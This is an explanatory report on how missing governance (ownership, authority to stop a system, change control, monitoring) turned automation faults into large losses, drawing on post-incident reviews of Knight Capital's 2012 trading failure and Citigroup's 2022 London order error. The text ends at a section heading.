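# Automation failures caused by missing governance: what post-incident reviews found in trading, aviation and software operations

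## Governance failure, model error and the reviews that tell them apart

Automated systems send orders to stock exchanges, help to fly airliners, distribute software updates and run data centres. When these systems have done serious harm, official and company inquiries since 2012 have often placed much of the responsibility on the organisation that ran the system, rather than on technical faults such as bugs or bad predictions. Some investigators found that no one was responsible for the system. In other cases, staff had no agreed way to shut it off, or warnings reached people who did not act on them. Governance here means an organisation's arrangements for who is responsible for a system, who may change or stop it, and how problems are discovered.

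The evidence comes almost entirely from post-incident reviews, which are written inquiries into what happened and why. A review may be written by a regulator, an accident investigator, a legislature, an independent panel or the company itself. These reviewers differ considerably in what they can find out and what they want to show, so the same finding can deserve more trust from one than from another.

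### Three kinds of cause in one incident

A model error is a wrong output from a model or algorithm that is running as its makers intended. A software defect is a fault in code or configuration (the settings that tell a program how to run) that makes a system behave in unintended ways. A governance failure is harm that arose or spread because ownership, authority to stop the system, change control or monitoring was missing or failed. Change control means the rules on who may change a live system, who must check the change and how staff can undo it.

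An invented example shows how the three can combine. A chain of shops uses an automatic system to reorder electric fans, which cost it £20 each. A model forecasts next week's sales, and a program turns the forecast into an order and sends it to the supplier without human review. After a hot week, the model forecasts sales of 600 fans, but the weather has already cooled and the shops will sell only 200. This is a model error, because the model projected recent sales forward, as it was built to do. On its own, the error would leave the chain with 400 unwanted fans, which cost £8,000.

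A programmer has just introduced a software defect while changing the order form, and the system now sends quantities in boxes of twelve instead of single fans. The supplier receives an order for 7,200 fans, worth £144,000.

The supplier delivers 720 fans a day for ten days. On the second day the warehouse manager sees the pile and rings the buying department, but buying and IT each believe the other owns the system. An automatic email flagged the order as unusually large, but it went to an employee who left last year. Nobody had checked the programmer's change, and nobody is sure who may cancel the order, so all ten lorries arrive. If someone had cancelled at the end of the second day, the chain would have had 1,240 surplus fans instead of 7,000. The governance failure therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the loss, which came after a person had noticed the problem.

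US bank regulators partly recognise the distinction between governance failure and model error. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve and two other agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. But they define a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and they exclude simple rule-based software. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, telling banks to rely on their general risk management for such tools. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely for a forecasting model without ever reviewing simple software such as an order form.

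### Who owned it, who could stop it, who was watching

Three questions apply to every case. Who owned the system? Who could stop it? Who was watching it?

An owner is the named person or team answerable for a system's behaviour and for fixing its known faults. Using a system every day or paying for it does not make a department its owner. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies describe a similar arrangement as sound practice for models, in which a bank sets out which individuals are responsible at each stage from development to monitoring.

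Override authority is both the recognised right to stop or countermand an automated system and the practical means of doing so. The warehouse manager lacked the right, but a director who had it would have been little better off without a password or the telephone number of someone who had one.

Monitoring means watching a running system so that someone who can act on abnormal behaviour learns of it. By this definition, the chain did not monitor its fan orders, even though its software correctly detected the problem and sent an email about it.

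Some controls work even if nobody notices a problem. A hard block is an automatic limit that the user cannot override, such as a rule that rejects any fan order above £20,000. A soft warning, by contrast, is an alert that the user can dismiss, and users who see many of them may well dismiss the one that matters. In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a few machines first, so that a fault shows before it reaches all of them. The chain could have tried its new order form in one shop first. These controls are technical, but they are also part of governance, because someone has to decide to install them, set the limit and say who may raise it.

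### A test for governance failure

Two further questions help to sort the causes of an incident:

1. The fault question: would the harm have occurred had the model and code been faultless?
2. The containment question: would an ordinary control have contained it despite the fault?

If the answer to the fault question is yes, the cause lies outside the model and the code. A buyer who typed 7,200 instead of 200 into a flawless ordering system would still have filled the warehouse. If the answer is no, the fault was necessary to the harm, but the containment question still has to be answered. A yes to that question means governance failed, even if a defect started the incident.

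For the fans, the answer to the fault question is no, because a faultless system would have ordered 200. The answer to the containment question is yes, because a £20,000 limit would have held back the £144,000 order. If the forecast had been the only error, the order would have been for 600 fans, or £12,000. The limit would have let that order through, and the £8,000 loss would have been purely a model error.

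A control counts as "ordinary" only if, before the incident, a rule required it, the organisation's own policy prescribed it or comparable organisations commonly used it. This definition guards against hindsight bias, which makes a control that would have prevented an accident look more obvious than it was. "Contained" covers harm that a control would have prevented or made much smaller.

Accident investigators reason in a similar way. The textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* describes counterfactual reasoning, or asking what would have happened if something had been different, as a way to separate causes from background. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses this reasoning to define a contributing factor as an event or condition without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. A condition also qualifies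 if, without it, another contributing factor would probably not have existed, so a missing code review can count because it let a defect through. In the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, "probable" means a likelihood of 66% or more, which falls between the civil and criminal standards of proof.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international rules for air accident investigation, has a lower threshold. Under its *Annex 13* (2020), a condition is a contributing factor if its absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe, even slightly. Suppose a second programmer would have spotted the box-of-twelve fault four times in ten. ICAO would classify the missing check as a contributing factor, while the ATSB would list it as an "other factor that increased risk".

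In the cases that follow, a "contributing factor" is a condition that made an incident more likely or worse without being its sole cause, which is close to ICAO's meaning. The containment question has a stricter standard, which is that the control would probably have worked. Where the evidence shows only that it might have, the finding is weaker. Such judgements can be disputed. At an inquest into a 2005 air crash in Queensland, lawyers for Australia's aviation regulator accused the ATSB of bias towards organisational causes, though the coroner disagreed (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

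### Settled enforcement orders

The trading cases rest largely on enforcement orders, in which a financial regulator sets out how a firm broke the rules and imposes a penalty. Most such cases end in a settlement, but investigators can compel evidence before then. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can subpoena documents and testimony. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require firms to produce documents and individuals to answer questions, and under its *Enforcement Guide* (2025) those who refuse may face contempt proceedings. The main gap is the firm's own investigation of the incident, which it can withhold if legal privilege protects it.

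A firm that settles with the SEC usually neither admits nor denies the findings. From 1972 the SEC also refused to settle unless the firm promised not to deny them in public. It dropped that condition in May 2026 and committed not to enforce the promises firms had already made. In *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the commissioners acknowledged that settling means giving up the chance to obtain findings of fact. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, repealed a similar policy soon afterwards, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A firm's public silence about an older order therefore does not show that it agreed with the findings, because it had promised not to deny them.

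British settlements differ in that the FCA describes them as its own regulatory decisions, whose terms the firm accepts. It cuts the fine by 30%, 20% or 10% depending on how early the firm settles, and may offer the firm a meeting before negotiations start to point out factual errors. Citigroup's London trading arm did not dispute the findings against it in 2024 and paid £27.8 million instead of £39.7 million, according to the FCA (2024). The saving of nearly £12 million gave the firm a good reason not to dispute the findings, even if it disagreed with them.

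The regulator, too, has interests: it wants to deter other firms, and it must show that this one broke a rule. The rules for automated trading mostly require controls and supervision, and a bug is not in itself an offence, so an order will tend to emphasize missing controls even where a defect caused most of the damage. Settled orders are good evidence of dates, sums and the sequence of events, which usually come from the firm's own records, but weaker evidence of how much each cause mattered.

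### Accident investigations

The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) keeps the principle that the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must also make the investigating body independent of their aviation authorities, which leaves it free to criticise the regulator.

In the United States this body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It can enter accident sites, copy records and compel sworn testimony, and the U.S. Code lets it ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. The NTSB bars questions about fault or legal liability at its hearings. Claimants cannot use its probable-cause report as evidence in a trial for damages, as the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains, but they can obtain the factual material behind it.

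Under the NTSB's procedural rules (2021), an organisation whose staff or products played a role in an accident may join the investigation as a "party" and supply technical experts. If the organisation reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings, whereas a firm under FCA investigation may withhold a privileged report. A party's representatives certify on the NTSB's party form that they are not there to prepare for litigation. Their participation gives investigators knowledge that outsiders lack, but also makes the investigation partly dependent on people whose employer has a great deal at stake.

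Accident reports generally deserve more weight than other reviews because investigators can compel evidence and gain nothing from a finding of guilt. But investigators also write recommendations, which biases them towards looking for conditions that someone can change, and an organisation's procedures are easier to change than the weather or a pilot's reflexes.

### Legislative inquiries and independent panels

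A committee of the US Congress can subpoena internal documents and question executives under oath. It can also examine whether the regulator did its job, which the regulator's own enforcement staff are unlikely to do. But its members are politicians who gain from having someone clear to blame at a hearing, and the majority party usually controls the final report. An internal email that a committee publishes in full is strong evidence of what its author knew on that date, but the committee's account of why the company acted as it did calls for more caution.

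Independent panels vary most. A minister, a regulator or a company's board appoints outside experts and writes their terms of reference, and the experts usually depend on the cooperation of the organisation they are reviewing. One exception is the special board of inquiry that the U.S. Code allows for an air accident. It has one NTSB member and two members of the public appointed by the President, and it has the same powers as the NTSB. The public members may not have a financial interest in any aviation business involved in the accident. For other panels, it matters who chose the members and whether the terms of reference let them examine the body that appointed them.

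### Company post-mortems

Software companies write their own reviews, which engineers call post-mortems. The reviewers have all the logs and can talk to everyone involved, often within days, but no outsider checks the result and the company decides what to publish. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, recommends "blameless" reviews that cover what went wrong and never who did it, reasoning that people who fear public shame will hide facts. Google's engineers also call a good post-mortem a tool for restoring trust, and a company that wants its customers' trust back has a reason to present the problem as already solved.

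Google's engineers blamed one of the company's outages on both a bug and insufficient rate limits, which are caps on how much a program may do in a given time. An automatic program was retiring a single rack of servers, and staff reran it after a failure. The list of machines to retire was now empty. Because of the bug, the program treated the empty list as an instruction to apply no filter, and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Spare capacity elsewhere kept the effect on users small, though reinstalling the machines took two days. Without the bug there would have been no outage, and a tighter cap would have confined it to a few machines. Admissions like the one about rate limits are the most credible part of any company's account of itself, because the engineers could have blamed the bug alone and satisfied most readers.

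## Knight Capital, 2012: no procedure for stopping a trading system

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Five days later, investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for most of the company.

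The main source is the SEC's settled enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings. Press reports from the days after the incident fill some of the order's gaps, particularly on what the New York Stock Exchange did while the program was running, but several rely on anonymous sources.

### Parent and child orders

In 2011 and 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Much of its business came from other brokers, which passed on orders from their own customers. Many of these orders went through SMARS, an automatic router that sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

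When a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, the request reaches SMARS as a "parent" order. One exchange may not have all 1,000 on offer at a good price, so SMARS splits the parent into "child" orders, sending one for 600 shares to one exchange and one for 400 to another. If the second exchange can supply only 300, SMARS sends another child order for the missing 100. A router therefore needs a running count of the shares it has bought, or it will keep buying after it reaches 1,000.

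### How the fault developed, 2003–2012

Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of SMARS, in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order with a particular flag could still start it. In 2005 programmers moved the share counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter in Power Peg, which would now send child orders endlessly if started. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change and missed the fault.

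Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange created the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract small investors by offering them better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012, and the exchange planned to launch it on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's old flag to mark orders for the scheme. This was safe only if Power Peg had been removed from every server, because the flag would route orders to the scheme on servers with the new code but start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

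Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, although other groups in the firm had them for their own systems. Installing the code in stages could hardly have exposed this fault, because orders for the scheme did not start arriving until 1 August.

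### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01, when SMARS was handling some early orders for the new scheme. Another Knight system began sending automatic emails that referred to SMARS and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

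When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and rapidly sent child orders, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in the New York Times that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above the average for the previous seven days in the first minute of trading and 116% above it by the third. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as the market opened. Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The Journal's sources said that traders and supervisors at Knight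 had trouble finding which system was at fault. Two people told Bloomberg News that staff went through eight sets of software before they identified it.

During this search the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and restored an earlier version, a common response when trouble follows an update. But the earlier version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that started it, so orders on those seven servers set off the same fault as on the eighth.

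The SEC did not record when the removal happened. Volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, when it was six times greater than usual, and had fallen almost to its recent average by 10:15. A removal shortly before 9:58 would fit that pattern, but so would other explanations. It is also unclear who stopped the trading. The Journal's sources said the exchange called Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off", whereas the SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending orders.

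### What the orders cost

In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks, a net long position. In the other 74 it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, having sold shares it didn't own and now had to buy back.

Knight's own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in one small company, Wizzard Software, rose from $3.50 to more than $14. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the start of trading, so Knight had to honour the rest. Knight arranged to sell the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount. It later put the total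 loss from the incident at $461.1 million.

### A $2 million limit with no connection to trading

Knight put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order, including the unwanted trades of 1 August, into a holding account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the combined value of its long and short positions. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so SMARS kept trading after the account exceeded it.

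A rough calculation shows how early an automatic limit would have acted:

- The final gross position was $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion.
- Spread over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, this is about $2.5 million a second.
- At that rate the account would have reached $2 million in about 0.8 seconds.

The calculation assumes the position grew evenly, which it did not. It probably grew slowly at first, since the New York Times figures show 12% extra volume in the first minute and roughly 600% at the peak. If the position grew in line with the extra volume, the rate in the first minute was at least a fiftieth of the average, because the average cannot have been higher than the peak. Even at that rate, the account would have reached its limit in about 41 seconds.

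The exact time matters little, because a limit on position size works at any speed. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final position. With a $2 million limit, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000, plus losses from some orders already on their way to the exchanges.

Because the 33 Account also held positions from other sources, a $2 million hard block might have interrupted normal business, and Knight might have had to raise it. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds at the average rate and kept the loss to around $14 million.

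Knight relied on people watching a program called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON raised no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and gave inaccurate figures, as it did on 1 August. Senior staff who saw the 33 Account growing could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

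### Who could stop SMARS

Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. Staff can disconnect a system without understanding what is wrong with it, and the SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to do so.

Most of Knight's loss came after people inside and outside the firm had seen that something was wrong. If somebody had disconnected SMARS at 9:35, when the exchange first called, the orders would have run for five minutes instead of 45. At the average rate, Knight would have built up a ninth of its final position and lost about $50 million. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because trading started slowly.

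Knight had reason to hesitate. It was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares for others. Fortune (2012) pointed out that other high-speed traders can switch off at the first sign of trouble, while market makers must stay open unless there is a major error. Disconnecting SMARS would also have disrupted service to customers on the day the new scheme began. The engineer John Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange's 2015 trading halt in terms of "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up one goal to protect a more important one. Such decisions are hard to make in a few minutes if nobody has agreed beforehand who may make them.

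Knight had no procedure for disconnecting SMARS, but the SEC's findings do not establish the reason for the delay. The technicians may have lacked the authority to disconnect it, lacked a quick way to do so, or had both and kept looking for the fault.

### The market access rule

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to US stock exchanges. When the SEC (2010) adopted the rule, it gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Twenty-one months later, Knight's unwanted position was nine times that amount.

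The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to:

- reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit
- reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

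Brokers had to comply with the rule from July 2011. Knight's compliance department began assessing the firm's controls before that date and concluded they were adequate. The staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that PMON could not block an order. Later reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting the written description of the controls, which for almost a year left out a trading desk that had recently made erroneous trades.

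In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The wording broke the rule but probably did not affect the events of August, since a correctly worded certificate would have rested on the same inadequate reviews.

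An earlier incident gave Knight a better chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, staff used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning a trading desk was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These measures addressed that accident, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders with nothing to stop them. If it had, it might have found the gap in SMARS nine months before the 2012 failure.

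### Was it a governance failure?

A software defect caused the harm, which would not have occurred if the code on all eight servers had been free of faults. SMARS made no forecasts, and the customers' orders were genuine. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said the next day that the problem lay in the firm's infrastructure, not in its quantitative trading tools, Bloomberg News reported.

The answer on containment varies more, because the missing controls differed in how common they were and how well they would have worked.

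| Missing control | Was it ordinary in 2012? | Would it have contained the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic capital limit for the whole firm | Yes, the rule required it | Almost certainly |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Probably, since the rule required controls against duplicate orders | Very probably, if it blocked orders and did not merely report them |
| Instructions on when to disconnect | Probably, since traders elsewhere described off switches as standard | Most of it, if staff had acted by 9:35 |
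| Second technician checking the installation | Probably, since other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code | Probably, if the checker had looked at all eight servers |
| Treating the reject emails as alerts | Uncertain | Possibly, since staff had 89 minutes but would have had to work out what the message meant |
| Retest of Power Peg in 2005 | Uncertain | Possibly |

The capital limit alone would have been enough to stop the trading system. Knight already knew the idea, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a limit on profit and loss.

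The case for the other controls is weaker. The SEC wrote that a double-check of the installation "could have" revealed the missed server, not that it would have. The rule did not mention software installation, and the SEC relied on the rule's general requirement for reasonably designed controls. WilmerHale observed in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that some of these findings resembled a separate technology regulation, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted. Knight could fairly have complained that the SEC was judging its software practices by a standard that was still being written.

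Allspaw criticized the order more broadly in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013). He argued that a list of broken rules does not explain an accident, because it covers what people failed to do and leaves out why their actions made sense to them. For example, engineers everywhere receive automatic messages that they have learned to ignore, and few could list all the unused code in their systems. Allspaw also suspected that judgments such as "reasonable" depended on the outcome. Knight's staff believed their controls were adequate the day before the accident, and probably nobody would have called them reckless if the loss had been $1,000. He noted that electronic trading has no independent investigator comparable to the NTSB in aviation.

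Allspaw passed over the SEC's findings on capital limits, writing that they had little value for explanation or prevention. He is right about explanation. The SEC did not find out why programmers left Power Peg in place, why the emails went to people who did not read them, or why nobody connected the 33 Account to a limit, all questions an accident investigator would have asked. But the arithmetic suggests that the findings do have value for prevention, and his objection about hindsight does not apply to the capital limit, because the rule had explicitly required one before the accident.

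Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on 189 interviews with people in financial markets and on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that some technologies will produce accidents however well people manage them, because their parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for anyone to step in. Knight's displaced counter, reused flag and one forgotten server fit this description well. But a limit on the firm's total position works even if nobody foresaw the fault, so the theory explains why something went wrong at Knight better than it explains why the failure cost $461 million.

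Min and Borch favour stronger safeguards inside firms, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. The firms they interviewed between 2017 and 2020 generally had kill switches to cancel all their outstanding orders, and European rules by then required effective controls on trading algorithms. But Min and Borch also point out that an automatic stop that protects one firm can harm the market if many firms stop at once. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, many algorithms stopped trading automatically because they had received doubtful data, and their withdrawal made the fall worse.

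### The penalty and later enforcement

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost it. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it responded to incidents and whether capital limits automatically blocked orders. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but the consultant's decision was final. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards. These terms gave the consultant more independence than most company-appointed panels have. However, the order required the consultant to report only to Knight and the SEC's staff, so outsiders had no guaranteed way to learn what the review found.

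The Knight case was the first that the SEC itself brought under the market access rule, according to its press release (SEC, 2013). Exchanges had already used the rule against Jefferies in 2011 and Woodmere Trading in 2012. Six months after the Knight order, SEC staff published guidance, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), and warned that the answers were staff opinions and not rules.

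In a recent case, controls existed but were too weak. The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) for setting one of its volume limits too high to support its other controls, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* appears to describe the same settlement without naming the firm. For shares priced above $50, the broker allowed orders up to 5% from the market price, while the exchange's guideline for obvious errors was 3%. Until July 2025, TD Securities also had no adequate system for recording and reviewing the soft warnings its traders overrode, so supervisors could not reliably tell whether the traders had good reasons.

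## Citigroup, 2022: missing order limits and unescalated alerts

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls stopped most of the order, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it 14 minutes later. Share prices across Europe fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

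At Knight, the unwanted orders came from old code that nobody meant to run. Citigroup's trading algorithm worked properly, but it carried out an instruction that a person had entered by mistake.

The main sources are two settled decisions dated 17 May 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) deals mostly with the day of the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, also covers the previous four years in its *Final Notice* (2024). The usual caution about settled findings applies, but the PRA's findings on missing controls have some independent support because it had ordered an outside expert to review the incident.

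### Basket trades and the VWAP algorithm

A client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices in many countries. If Citigroup bought them, it would lose money when shares fell. A bank in this position usually hedges by selling some of the shares in the index, so that a gain on one side offsets a loss on the other. The trader planned to hedge part of the European exposure, starting with $58 million.

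An index can contain hundreds of companies, and entering an order for each would take too long. In a basket trade, the trader picks an index and a total size, and software works out how many shares of each company to buy or sell. This basket contained 349 stocks in 13 countries.

Selling a large amount at once pushes the price down, so traders often use an algorithm that spreads the sales over the day. The trader chose one based on the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of a share over a period, with larger trades counting for more:

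VWAP = total value of the shares traded ÷ number of shares traded

If 100 shares trade at $10 and 300 trade at $12, the VWAP is $4,600 ÷ 400 = $11.50. To sell at close to this average, the algorithm follows the market's usual pattern of activity. If a tenth of a company's daily trading normally happens in the first hour, the algorithm sells about a tenth of the order in that hour. It does not check the size of the order, so if the order is thousands of times too large, each sale will be too.

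### A value in the quantity field

A tool that traders used to work out the contents of a basket was unavailable that morning, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE had two fields for the size of a basket, "Notional" for a value in dollars and "Quantity" for a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity".

One unit of the index was worth $7,684.40, which made the basket more than 7,600 times as large as the trader intended.

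A failed data feed then hid the mistake. To check the order's size, the trader looked at a field that normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index's last closing price. The feed for that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million, and the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

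### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

PTE checked the basket first and then passed what remained to CitiSmart, the system that ran the VWAP algorithm. The FCA traced the money through both systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Blocked on arrival at CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
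| Reached the VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

CitiSmart blocked the seven orders because of missing data and closed markets, not because of their size. Four automatic controls caused the 242 suspensions. One suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, and it caught only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it in the next two years. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have made the sales significantly smaller.

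The algorithm also limited the damage because it was scheduled to spread the sales over the whole day. After 14 minutes, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. The FCA found that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected, so this case involved no model error.

### The missing hard block

PTE had hard blocks on individual stock orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none on the total value of a basket. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, which explains why the $2 billion limit did not stop most of them.

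Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard block to whole baskets since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. Citigroup had never added the block to the version of PTE that London used. The FCA found that with the block in place, PTE would have cancelled the entire basket and nothing would have reached the market. Even a $400 billion limit would have stopped the $444 billion order.

London lacked another hard block that Citigroup used elsewhere in the same system. PTE rejected any order that a trader sent straight to an exchange if it exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily trading volume. For orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms, PTE only gave a soft warning when they exceeded 30%. The 95% block would also have stopped every order in the basket.

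### 711 warnings in one box

At 08:56, PTE displayed a pop-up box with 711 messages, of which 65 reported hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible. To read every message, the trader had to scroll through about 40 screens, but PTE did not require this. The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click.

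One of the warnings concerned the total value of the basket, which Citigroup called the "wave notional" and which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. A trader had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this warning, and it did not state the value because the data feed had failed. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

A second box, "Final Trade Confirmation", did give the total, about $196 billion after the hard blocks. The trader clicked "OK". Neither regulator explained why, but habit probably played a part. In November 2020 another trader on the desk had closed a PTE pop-up that pointed to a real problem with an order, and explained that traders often received it because of issues with market data and price limits. An internal audit had found three months earlier that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft warnings in PTE were appropriate,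 so Citigroup was poorly placed to notice if traders had stopped reading the warnings.

The crash led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, to review how firms check orders before sending them, including their use of hard and soft blocks, as ESMA (2024) announced. The review found that most firms had such controls but that they were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed with advice on design:

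- Traders should not be able to get round a hard block by cutting an order into smaller pieces.
- A soft block should have a lower threshold than the hard block, and dismissing it should take some effort, such as entering the order details again.
- Several soft warnings at once should alert the staff who monitor trading, as well as the trader.

The advice is not binding. Re-entering the details might not have exposed this error, because the trader believed 58 million was the right number and could have typed it into the same field again. An alert to other staff would have been more likely to catch it, but only if somebody was reading the alerts.

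### Who was watching

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders. One of its posts had been vacant for a year, despite efforts to fill it, and on 2 May the team was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the trader placed the order, the desk handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients.

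The handover was planned, so monitoring was nominally continuous, but the covering desk did not usually deal with suspended orders from Citigroup's own traders. The FCA described the cover arrangement as "a general understanding".

Within six seconds of 08:56:40, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, each for an incoming order of more than $25 million. The alerts appeared in the monitoring system that the covering desk was now responsible for, which also showed that all the orders came from one desk and trader. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they phoned Citigroup's trading desks and searched news services for the cause. They learned that the cause was Citigroup's own order only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled it.

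A separate team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched all of Citigroup's markets for disorderly trading. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts from CitiSmart, along with most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. As at Knight, where the warning emails went unread, the software had detected the problem in time.

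The trader discovered the error after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion but found a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. Unlike Knight's technicians, the trader knew which system to use and could cancel the order without finding a fault in any code. The cancellation still took several attempts and went through at 09:10:30.

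It is hard to say how much difference better monitoring would have made. The PRA thought the trader could have cancelled the order immediately if someone had passed on the first alerts. The FCA said only that escalation might have led to an earlier cancellation. The main European index fell by 4% within five minutes, so staff would have had to read the alerts, find the trader and get the order cancelled in two or three minutes to prevent much of that fall. They would have had more time to reduce Citigroup's own loss.

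### The market fall and the $48 million loss

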